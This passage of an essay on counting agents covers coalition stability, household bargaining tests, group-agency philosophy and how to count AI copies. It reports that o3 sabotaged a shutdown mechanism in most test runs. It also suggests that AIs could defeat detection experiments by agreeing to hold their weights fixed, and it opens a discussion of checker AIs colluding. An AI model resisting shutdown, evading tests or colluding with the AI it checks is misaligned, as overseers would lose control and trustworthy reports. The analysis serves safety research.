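If one of the three firms leaves, the other two would earn 8 each as a pair but 9 each apart, so they split up. The firm that left then earns 9. It can foresee this, so it stays, and the three firms remain a single bloc. If one of the three neighbours leaves, the other two get 7 each as a pair but only 6 each apart, so they stay together and build a smaller wall. The neighbour who left keeps the 16, and the group settles into two blocs with a total of 30 instead of 36.

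Many economists expect parties to exploit every possible gain if they have full information and can make binding agreements. Ray and Vohra proved that this can fail with as few as three players. In their example, each player gets 2.6 if all three act separately. If one leaves the group, that player gets 3.7 and the other two get 2.7 each, so those two stay together. Any plan for all three gives somebody less than 3.7, and that player leaves, even though some plan for all three would give each of them more than the split does. The result still holds after small changes in the payoffs, but it depends on the rule that nobody who leaves can return.

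For firms like those in the table, Ray and Vohra found that the full group can hold together with three, four or nine firms but not with five, six, seven or eight. It holds together when the smaller groupings that might replace it would themselves break up.

Foresight can also hold a group together when any two members could gain at first by expelling the third. The survey describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which three politicians with 4, 5 and 6 units of power share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. Any two can expel the third and take the third's share. But the stronger of the two would then have a majority and could expel the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses to take part.

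A theory of foresight also has to limit what a departing coalition can do. Harsanyi's 1974 theory let a coalition decide how outsiders would divide their own gains. In one example from the survey, three members can make 6 and a fourth contributes nothing, yet under Harsanyi's theory a division that gives the fourth member 4 is stable. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, call this power over outsiders "clearly unsatisfactory" and propose a version without it.

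### Counting the blocs

These theories suggest counting the agents in a group by finding a stable partition and counting its blocs. Members of a bloc coordinate by binding agreement and treat other blocs as rivals. This method is attractive in the three-firm example because a bloc's earnings depend only on the number of blocs. With m blocs in the market, each earns 144/(m + 1)², however many firms it contains. A merged pair earns 16 in total, the same as the single firm competing with it, so a customer would find the market no different from one with two firms.

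The count is less clear when alliances overlap. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, 2014) studies agents that divide their resources among several coalitions. Suppose the theorem AI runs half its machines with the medicine AI and half with the weather AI, and gets 3 from each project. There are two alliances, but no partition describes them, because the theorem AI belongs to both.

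*Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014), a second paper with the same main title, points out that the stability of this arrangement depends on how the partners respond to a partial withdrawal. If the theorem AI could get 4 by using the half it had committed to the weather AI for a project of its own, it would have 7 instead of 6. But if the medicine AI responded by ending its alliance too, the theorem AI might be left with only 4. That threat gives the theorem AI a reason to stay in its alliance with the weather AI, even though the medicine AI and the weather AI have no deal with each other.

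Blocs can also re-form for each issue. Suppose the three AIs vote on three proposals, each of which gives a different pair 3 apiece and takes 7 from the remaining AI. If they settle each proposal separately, the pair that benefits passes it every time, so each vote has two blocs, whose members change from vote to vote. Each AI wins twice and loses once, for a total of −1, so all three would prefer a binding deal to reject every proposal. If they can make that deal beforehand, they form one bloc.

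Even on a single issue, the number of blocs may never settle. In another version of the neighbours example in Ray and Vohra's survey, agreements last only one period and a neighbour who leaves gets 19. The other two then split up, so that everyone gets 6, and afterwards all three reunite. Leaving brings 19 + 6 = 25 over two periods, against 24 for staying, so somebody always leaves again. The group keeps cycling through one, two and three blocs, and each neighbour averages about 9.7 per period instead of 12. With the original payoff of 16, leaving would bring only 22, and patient neighbours would stay together.

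Longer-lasting agreements help groups reach efficient outcomes. Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, assume that a deal can change only if everyone who signed it consents. They prove that the group always ends up at an efficient outcome and stays there if a coalition's worth doesn't depend on how outsiders group themselves. If it does, some groups of four never reach an efficient outcome.

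Finally, several partitions may be stable at once. In the original flood-wall game, any of the three neighbours could be the one who leaves, which changes who is in each bloc but not the number of blocs. Under the 1997 rules, however, the partition with everyone apart is also stable, and it has three blocs. Ray and Vohra select the stable partition with the fewest blocs because they assume that everyone starts in the full group. In a theory by Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Licun Xue, blocs can also merge again, and the full group is stable, as is each of the two-bloc splits. The neighbours' payoffs are the same in all these cases, so the number of agents depends partly on how the neighbours are grouped at the start and whether those who leave can come back. Ray and Vohra call predicting the partition "a fundamental open problem".

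## Telling from behaviour how many agents there are

Theory can't always predict how many blocs a group will form, so an observer may have to infer the number from the group's behaviour. Economists have long faced this problem with families. Surveys record what a household buys, but usually not who chose it or who used it. Economists have tried to tell from these records whether a couple spends like one person or like two people with an efficient deal.

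### Two models of a household

The unitary model treats a household as a single maximiser with one utility function and one budget. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that a family might reach a consensus about what it wants, and Gary Becker suggested in 1981 that a dominant member might decide for everyone. In either case, what the household buys depends on its total income and not on which member receives it, a property known as income pooling.

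The collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed from 1988, gives each partner a separate utility function and assumes only that they reach efficient decisions. By the earlier argument about efficient plans, the couple maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities at any given moment. But the weights can change with prices, incomes and anything else that affects what each partner could get without the other. If the weights never change, the collective model makes the same predictions as the unitary one.

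### How prices can reveal a second member

Economists summarise the way a buyer responds to prices in the Slutsky matrix, which has a row and a column for each good. To find the entry in row i and column j, raise the price of good j slightly and give the buyer just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. The entry is the resulting change in purchases of good i, per unit of price. In symbols,

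Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂Y,

where x stands for quantities, p for prices and Y for total spending.

For a single maximiser, this matrix is symmetric. If a compensated buyer rents 3 more units of storage when the price of chips rises by a dollar, it will buy 3 more chips when the price of storage rises by a dollar. This is because when the price of chips rises by a cent, the smallest budget that keeps the buyer at its present utility rises by a cent for each chip bought. The buyer's purchases are therefore the slopes of a single function, which gives this smallest budget at any set of prices. The effect of one good's price on purchases of another is a second derivative of that function, and the order of differentiation doesn't change the result.

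Now suppose the buyer is the theorem AI and the medicine AI with a shared budget, and they renegotiate whenever prices change. The theorem AI would need a lot of chips if it worked alone, so more expensive chips worsen its disagreement point. The bargain then gives more weight to the medicine AI, which wants more storage. When the price of chips rises by a dollar, the pair rents 3 more units of storage because of the price and another 2 because the medicine AI has more say. If the price of storage doesn't affect either AI's disagreement point, a one-dollar rise in that price still leads to only 3 more chips. The two entries are now 5 and 3, so the matrix is not symmetric.

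The departure from symmetry has a definite form. The pair's matrix is

S = Σ + uvᵀ,

where Σ is the symmetric matrix the pair would have if its weights were fixed, vⱼ is the shift in weight when good j becomes dearer, and uᵢ is the change in purchases of good i for each unit of that shift. Every price affects the balance of power through the same number, so each column of the extra term is a multiple of the same list u. A matrix like this has a rank of one. A group of K members has K − 1 independent relative weights, each of which contributes one such term, so the extra term has a rank of at most K − 1.

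Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived this condition for households. Chiappori and Ekeland (2006), in *The micro economics of group behavior*, then found restrictions that the spending of an efficient group of any given size must meet. These restrictions are also locally sufficient, meaning that over a small enough range of prices and budgets, any spending pattern that meets them could have come from some efficient group of that size. Their result allows for any tastes, any mixture of shared and private goods, and any way of deciding that gives an efficient result.

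An observer can turn the condition into a count by subtracting the matrix's transpose from the matrix. The symmetric part cancels, and each relative weight adds at most 2 to the rank of what remains. If that rank is 4, for example, an efficient group must have at least three members. The observer needs records of at least three goods to rule out a single maximiser, five to rule out an efficient pair and seven to rule out an efficient trio, because with fewer goods the rank can't get high enough.

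Browning and Chiappori tested the theory on Canadian surveys of household spending that covered both couples and people living alone. The people living alone served as a check on the method, because if their spending had also violated symmetry, the statistical model would probably have been at fault. Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. For couples, they also rejected income pooling but did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions. The couples therefore looked like two efficient bargainers rather than one maximiser, as the theory predicts. However, noisy data can hide violations of the collective model's restrictions, so the result is stronger evidence against one decision-maker than for exactly two.

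The count also assumes that households are efficient, and some are not. In Burkina Faso, Christopher Udry found that families farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, other things being equal. They could probably have harvested more by moving some labour and fertiliser from the men's plots to the women's. Lundberg and Pollak, in *Efficiency in Marriage*, argue that such losses are plausible whenever a decision today affects bargaining power tomorrow. Spouses can seldom make binding promises, so a wife might refuse a move that would raise the couple's joint income because it would weaken her position in later disagreements. If a household like this fails the rank test for two members, the cause may be inefficient bargaining rather than a hidden third decision-maker.

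### Changing what one member could get alone

A second test holds prices and the budget fixed and changes only one member's disagreement point, which is what it would get if there were no deal. When another data centre offered to host the theorem AI, the medicine AI's relative weight halved, although the theorem AI never took the offer. A single agent that cared about both theorems and medicines would have had no reason to change its plans. So if the group's joint aim changes when a member's disagreement point does, its members are still bargaining.

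This test can also show how many agents there are. Suppose all three AIs in the data centre share a budget, every good costs a dollar a unit, and an observer records how their purchases change after each of three events.

| Event | Chips | Storage | Laboratory supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem AI gets an outside offer | +4 | +2 | −6 |
| The medicine AI gets an outside offer | −2 | −1 | +3 |
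| The weather AI gets an outside offer | +3 | −3 | 0 |

The second row is the first multiplied by −½, so a single shifting weight could explain both, and two members would be enough. The third row is not a multiple of the first, so at least two relative weights are moving and the group has at least three members. In general, the minimum number of members is one more than the number of independent patterns, if the events affect only the weights. The patterns must also agree with the price test. For a couple, an outside offer should change purchases in the same proportions as the list u.

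Real events rarely affect only a fallback. A change in American welfare payments for single mothers comes close, because a married woman can't claim them but could if she left. *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher, 2014) cites a study by Luis Rubalcava and Duncan Thomas, who found that the generosity of these payments affected what couples bought, even though the couples weren't receiving them.

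### From the wallet to the purse

The best-known test of this kind uses a British reform of the late 1970s. Until then, parents had received much of their state support through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. In April 1977 the government introduced Child Benefit, a cash payment to the mother, and phased out the tax allowance over the next two years. Under income pooling, moving money from one parent to the other should not affect what a family buys. But a 1997 paper by Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's after the reform.

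The reform covered every family with children, so the study had no unaffected parents to use as a comparison group. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, reproduced the result but found that childless couples, whom the reform did not affect, had also begun to spend relatively more on women's clothing. With these couples as a control group, the reform's effect was no longer statistically significant. Hotchkiss concluded that the data could not rule out either bargaining or income pooling.

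Jennifer Ward-Batts later used records of individual households and a wider range of goods. After the reform, families with children spent a larger share of their budgets on toys, children's pocket money, and restaurant and takeaway meals, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. Ward-Batts found no similar shifts among childless couples. A general change in fashion is therefore a less likely explanation, because it would have had to change how parents spent their money but not how childless couples did.

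Fisher studied a similar change from 2003, when the government split a tax credit for working families in two. The old credit usually came with the father's wages. After the change, most of the support for children went to whichever parent the couple named as the main carer, who in October 2003 was the woman in 87 per cent of couples. Since only poorer families received much of the credit, Fisher could compare their spending with that of middle-income families over the same period. The poorer families began to spend more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling and on maintenance payments, which often support a man's children from an earlier relationship.

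Some of the strongest effects were on things the whole family uses. Spending on the home rose and spending on holidays fell. Fisher (2015) suggests that a man who thinks the relationship may end would rather have a holiday now than improvements to a house he might have to leave. When Fisher repeated the analysis with imaginary reforms in place of the real one, none had a statistically significant effect, so chance is a less likely explanation. The results conflict with income pooling, but they don't show that the parents had an efficient deal. Fisher thinks they are consistent with a model in which each partner pays separately for the household goods he or she cares about most.

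Even a perfect experiment of this kind could miss bargaining. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, point out that the disagreement point in a marriage may be an uncooperative marriage instead of divorce. Each partner then falls back on a traditional role, and it can matter who receives the child allowance while they are together. If the fallback is divorce, and the mother would receive the allowance after a divorce either way, they conclude that paying it to one parent or the other during the marriage has the same effect on how the couple shares its resources. A couple that didn't respond to the reform might therefore have pooled its income, or it might have kept bargaining with a fallback that the reform didn't change.

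Households can also respond unusually to a benefit without bargaining. In *Who benefits from Child Benefit?*, Blow, Walker and Zhu (2006) studied changes in the amount of Child Benefit after it had become established as a payment to mothers. They estimated that couples with one child spent more than half of each extra pound on alcohol, but only when the parents hadn't anticipated the change. They infer that parents protect spending on their children from surprises, good or bad, and adjust their own spending instead. One parent who controlled the whole budget could behave in the same way.

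*Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) estimates that women's relative share of household resources within couples rose by 12 to 13 percentage points, which brought them roughly level with men. It attributes much of the rise to changes in characteristics related to women's bargaining power. The estimate assumes that households contain separate people with separate shares, so it measures how the balance between partners has shifted but cannot independently test whether couples act as one.

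### Counting rankings

Both of these tests need either prices or events that change a fallback. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), by Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, gives a test that needs only a record of what was chosen from each menu of options. (Gil Kalai is not the Kalai of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.) The test is to find the smallest set of rankings such that at least one of them ranks each chosen option as the best on its menu. If one ranking fits all the choices, a single consistent agent could have made them.

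In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the waiter offers only salmon or steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, so describing them takes two. But there is only one diner, who switches for a good reason, since a kitchen that can cook snails can probably cook a good steak.

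However erratic the choices, n − 1 rankings are enough for n options. At least one option, say salmon, is not chosen from the full menu. For each other option, there is a ranking that puts it first and salmon second. Any choice other than salmon fits the ranking that puts that choice first, so a choice of steak fits the ranking with steak at the top. Whenever the diner chose salmon, at least one other option was missing from the menu, and the ranking with that missing option at the top makes salmon the best of what was left.

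Kalai and colleagues also proved that, as the number of options n grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than n − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. With three options, 6 of the 24 possible patterns fit a single ranking; with four, only 24 of 20,736 do. A long record of choices that fits one or two rankings is therefore strong evidence of some underlying order. An observer learns very little from a count near the maximum, because someone choosing at random would probably produce it too.

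Even a low count may not match the number of members. Suppose the theorem AI ranks schedule A first, C second and B third, while the medicine AI ranks B first, C second and A third. If they compromise on C when it's available and choose A when it isn't, all their choices fit the ranking C, A, B. The count is one, although there are two AIs and neither holds that ranking. If three AIs instead vote on schedules two at a time, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two rankings are enough to explain these results, although there are three voters. The method works best for groups that let different members decide on different occasions, because each choice then comes from one member's ranking.

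### Groups and individuals that look alike

No record of choices, however long, can distinguish an efficient group with fixed weights from a single agent that maximises the same weighted sum. If the theorem AI and the medicine AI had made a binding deal that fixed their weights at 1 to 4, the outside offer would not have changed their plans. The tests can therefore detect separate members only while they are still bargaining, which makes the group's terms unstable and means it can't be represented as a single agent across the situations studied.

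They can also undercount members who are still bargaining. Three AIs will look like two if only the theorem AI's strength relative to the other two ever changes, because a single number is then enough to describe every shift in power. Two AIs with the same aims will look like one however their weights change.

One agent can also be mistaken for several. A shopper might take high prices as a sign of quality, so that an expensive brand makes her care more about luxury and less about comfort. If she maximises a weighted sum of luxury and comfort, and the weights depend on prices, her spending has the same mathematical form as a couple's. Peter Kooreman's study of Dutch families, which Blow and colleagues discuss, suggests another way one person could fail these tests. Kooreman found that married couples with one child spent more of their child benefit than of their other income on children's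 clothes, and argued that the label on the money was responsible. A single parent who kept money in separate mental accounts could violate income pooling without bargaining with anyone. The Canadian result for people living alone suggests that individuals don't often look like couples in the price test, but this may not hold for other kinds of agent.

Even when an observer knows how many members a group has, the group's purchases may not reveal what each member wants. *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009) shows that different combinations of preferences and bargaining can in general produce the same group behaviour. The observer can usually tell these combinations apart if each member has no use for at least one good that the group buys. In the data centre, the theorem AI has no use for laboratory supplies and the medicine AI has none for proof-checking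 software, so their spending on these goods would help to show which AI's aims had gained weight in their joint decisions.

An experimenter could apply these methods to AI systems with tighter controls than economists have when studying families, by setting prices at random, restoring the systems to the same starting state after each trial, and making an offer to one AI while holding everything else fixed. But two AIs that recognised the experiment could defeat it by agreeing beforehand to keep their bargaining weights constant until it was over.

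## Telling from structure how many agents there are

Two AIs that keep their bargaining weights constant can look like a single agent in any record of their choices. An observer who can also see how they reach those choices has more evidence of how many agents there are. Philosophers have debated what such an observer should look for in courts, committees and companies, and computer scientists have proposed tests for machines. Most of these criteria concern integration, the test of unity that is hardest to judge from choices alone.

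### Overruling the members

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts with a case from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
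| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is found not liable if the judges vote only on liability, but liable if they vote on the premises and let the verdict follow. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that anyone who wants groups to decide by reasoned debate faces the same choice.

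List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee consistent results if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives them equal say, treats every proposition alike and always reaches a view. Suppose two of three judges think there was a valid contract, two think there was a breach, and two think the defendant is not liable. A rule that treats judges and propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Either result is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, it holds that there was no contract and no breach, but that the defendant is liable.

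A group that wants consistent views must therefore sometimes overrule most of its members, and may even overrule all of them. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each condition. If the group decides by majority vote on each condition, it makes the sacrifice even though every member opposes it. Like the two gentlemen who both wanted a duel, the workers agree on the conclusion for different reasons.

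Groups that settle one question at a time face the same problem. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, it can't simply count votes again if it wants its programme to be consistent.

List and Pettit later took this as a mark of group agency. A group that keeps its judgments consistent can hold a view that doesn't follow from its members' votes on the same issue, so in that sense it has a mind of its own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this after an empirical test, and concludes that the dilemma is about how to design institutions, not whether group minds exist. The objection is somewhat persuasive. The judges could enter their votes on the premises in a spreadsheet that works out the verdict, and few people would say that this made them an agent. A group agent needs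 consistent judgments, but a group can get them very easily.

### Reasoning as "we"

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. This means bringing all of one's beliefs and aims together, resolving the conflicts among them, and acting on the result. People often fail at this, but they treat the failure as something to put right. A group that makes this commitment about its joint projects can be an agent, and one human being could in principle contain several agents. The judges with the spreadsheet don't count as one agent unless they also care whether their verdicts make sense together. Two AIs that each run half the machines by an agreed formula and never consider each other's reasons don't count as one agent either.

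Susan Hurley and Michael Bacharach thought that the number of agents could change much faster than commitments of this kind usually do. In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Hurley argued that the individual is not the only possible unit of agency, because a person can ask "what should we do?" as well as "what should I do?" Bacharach, an economist, developed a similar idea in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), using a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

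A player who looks only for the best reply to the other's choice has no firm reason to choose High, even though it looks like the obvious choice, because Low is the best reply to Low. Players who ask what "we" should do compare the possible pairs of choices, see that High for both is best, and do their part. Bacharach thought that people reason this way when their frame, the set of concepts in which they see the problem, includes the group. Two people could therefore act as one agent at one time and as two at another, without any change in what they want.

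### Shared aims without shared information

Hi-Lo players are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, but neither knows anything that the other doesn't. Suppose the theorem AI and the medicine AI have merged into a successor that runs at two sites, and the cable between the sites fails. Each site has a job that is urgent half the time, and it can see only whether its own job is urgent. One backup battery can power either job, but if both sites draw on it at once, it cuts out and neither job runs. An urgent job is worth 10 and an ordinary one is worth 4.

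With the cable working, the successor would run an urgent job whenever there was one, for an average of ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5. Without it, the best plan is for one site always to use the battery and the other never to, which averages 7. The successor's aims are the same in both cases, so the difference of 1.5 is the cable's value by those aims, and it measures how much integration the successor has lost without the cable.

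The sites could also do worse than 7. If each uses the battery only when its own job is urgent, they succeed only when exactly one job is urgent, and average 5. Neither site can improve on this by changing its own rule alone, so team theorists call the plan person-by-person optimal. To get from 5 to 7, the sites have to change their rules together, as Bacharach's players do when they think as a group.

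Real AI groups can also share an aim and still coordinate badly. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of ten AIs each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The AIs couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to settle into different roles.

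One of Riedl's measures of whether such a group is more than a collection of individuals is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is member k's guess (adjusted for its share of the target), and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next one better than the members' separate guesses do, even when one adds up what each guess reveals.

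Riedl found signs of this kind of joint structure under all the prompts tested. But the AIs took on stable, complementary roles only when each had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do. So changing the prompt was enough to make the same model behave more like a unit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the result to argue that researchers should run such tests before they claim that a group of AIs is more than the sum of its parts.

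Joint information is weak evidence of unity on its own, however, because opponents can produce it too. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they don't. If the coins are fair, you can't predict the winner any better after seeing one coin, but you know who won once you see both. So an observer also needs to know what the members are trying to do.

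### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe became wider, so it isn't an agent.

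Their simplest example is a mouse on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and goes opposite its choice. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes opposite its choice three-quarters of the time, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left.

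The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. The mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is when getting the cheese affects nothing else, so the cheese is an end. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm links each decision to the ends it serves, then groups all connected decisions and ends into one agent. The number of separate groups is the number of agents.

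Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose what to do. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims for a high rating from the critic, so the method finds two agents. A coarser model of the same system, with fewer variables, contains one agent. They regard both models as accurate.

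Kenton and colleagues' method identifies only one agent when a human and a robot share a utility function but only the human knows the human's preferences. It does so because all the decisions serve the same end, and they consider this a mistake. In Marschak and Radner's terms, the human and robot are a team, and the algorithm detects their shared goal but not their separate information. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might tell such agents apart by what each can remember.

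*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more general criticism that the algorithm can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same, depending on whether the modeller included the extra variables that the method uses. The paper instead proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is, based on how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal.

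### Agents made of agents

The actor and critic might each be an agent and also form one together, just as a company and its employees can all be agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such cases. He wants a theory that describes agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to represent beliefs and goals, and to cover conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at the expense of its employees.

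Kulveit doesn't yet have such a theory. As a working test, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If this works well for both a group and its members, the group is an agent made of agents. Most corporations would pass, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably wouldn't.

A reviewer of Kulveit's post proposed a small formal model in which a choice shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each toss can show individual intent, because each player may believe that the other would exploit a fixed choice. But no utility function makes the two tosses the pair's single best plan, just as none made tossing a coin for a whole cake the single best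 plan for Alice and Bob. The players therefore show individual intent but not collective intent. If both had chosen heads, they would have shown both.

### Three hard cases

We can ask how many agents there are in a corporation, in a merged AI that still stores its makers' two utility functions, and in a pair of copies of one AI model. One copy is instructed to write a program and the other to find faults in it.

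| What the observer looks for | Corporation | Two copies | Merged AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that stay consistent | One agent, if its board ties each decision to earlier ones | Two, unless something reconciles their verdicts | One |
| Commitment to rational unity | One, if its managers reason from the company's standpoint | Two | One |
| Reasoning about what "we" should do | Varies with how the staff see the problem | One whenever both copies reason this way | One |
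| Shared aims and information | Seldom has either in full | Different tasks and separate information | Has both while its parts can communicate |
| Response to changes in what actions lead to | One or many, depending on the variables | Two, or one if the model covers only their training | One |
| Usefulness of treating it as an agent | One, made up of many | Two, perhaps within a larger one | One, perhaps made up of two |

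The merged AI is the easiest of the three cases. If an experimenter made medicines more valuable in one of its stored functions, the AI would change how it used all its machines. Both functions therefore guide the same decisions, so Kenton and colleagues' method puts them in one agent. If half the machines responded only to one function and the other half only to the other, the method would find two agents in a single program.

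The causal test can also distinguish a merger from a contract. Suppose the theorem AI and the medicine AI never merged, and each follows the formula they agreed on only because it would otherwise lose a deposit. In a model that leaves out the deposit, each AI's decisions seem to serve both utility functions, so the method finds one agent. A better model includes the deposit, so the experimenter can cancel it and see each AI stop responding to the other's utility function. The method then finds two agents.

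The copies are a harder case because they are so alike. A language model's weights are fixed after training, and Kenton and colleagues would usually call the training process an agent rather than the fixed policy, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment. On that reading, the copies come from one agent. But a modern model can also change its plans when told that its actions will have different effects, and each copy does this separately.

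In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review other candidates for the unit. The hardware is a poor one, because one chip can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. David Chalmers favours the "thread", which continues through a conversation even if the system switches models partway. Beckmann and Butlin find more support for the "virtual instance", which is one model running one conversation on whatever hardware it uses.

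Jonathan Birch objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that channels also carry the model's internal results from earlier steps to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or part of a word) draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these channels. None connect two copies in separate conversations, so on this view the copies count as two. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that we should count personas, which a model can adopt in many conversations. Two copies with the same persona might then count as one, despite their different tasks.

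Part of the disagreement is about whether to count kinds or individual things. Two people who own the same book, for example, have one title but two copies. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes this distinction and allows that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be two possible subjects of welfare.

### Whether there is a right number

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a frame. Their frame is the observer's set of choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Bacharach's frames, by contrast, belong to the players. Niels Bohr's example of the boundary problem was a stick in a person's hand, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of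 the surroundings. If the observer chooses the boundary, the number of agents also depends on that choice.

Practical needs support this view. A customer who rents machines from the merged AI can treat it as one agent, but an engineer about to cut the cable between its two sites should treat it as two decision-makers with the same aims. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

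But once someone has settled on a question, such as which punishments will deter, some counts predict better than others. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter them, the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

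Arbel and colleagues want the law to count AIs in the same way, by how their goals fit together. In their opening story, an AI makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home's internet connection, and one AI in the swarm breaks into a defence contractor's network. Whether the copies are one agent depends on whether a penalty for one matters to the rest. Identical instructions wouldn't settle this, because two copies told to help a user might each be satisfied if the other helped, or might each want to be the one that helped, just as someone who hopes to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it.

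Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman suggest a broader predictive standard, which Beckmann and Butlin describe. By this standard, an agent is a unit whose behaviour fits a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, and the system is divided no more finely than necessary. If we treated the programmer and the fault-finder as one agent, we would have to suppose that it wanted the program both to pass and to fail, so it is better to count them as two as long as each does its job.

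There is little evidence on how AIs treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions included a warning that this was the only copy and that it would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the warning may have increased resistance only by making shutdown sound more serious. A test that changed only the number of surviving copies would be better evidence.

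Because such facts are hard to establish, Arbel and colleagues propose a way for courts to avoid counting copies. AIs would act through "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own but AIs would run. Each corporation would hold its own money and computing power, and would pay for any harm it caused. The AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and corporations that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. Over time, each corporation should come to match one actual agent. This depends on AIs being able to tell which other AIs share their goals, and the difficulty of doing so is also one of the main obstacles to a merger.

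## Would AIs set to check each other make a deal instead?

Developers who use one AI to check another rely on the two remaining separate agents. A checker is an AI assigned to review, criticise or report on another AI's work. It is of little use if it benefits from approving bad work. Collusion is coordination among AIs against the purpose people gave them. If a checker and the AI it checks can bargain well enough, both may gain by colluding.

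### What the schemes assume

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge who may know much less than either. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) recounts that they proposed training the debaters by self-play in a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses. A debater should then expose its opponent's lies because that is how it wins. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that both debaters in such a game be honest when each is playing its best response to the other, and that debaters with realistic computing power be able to reach that point in training.

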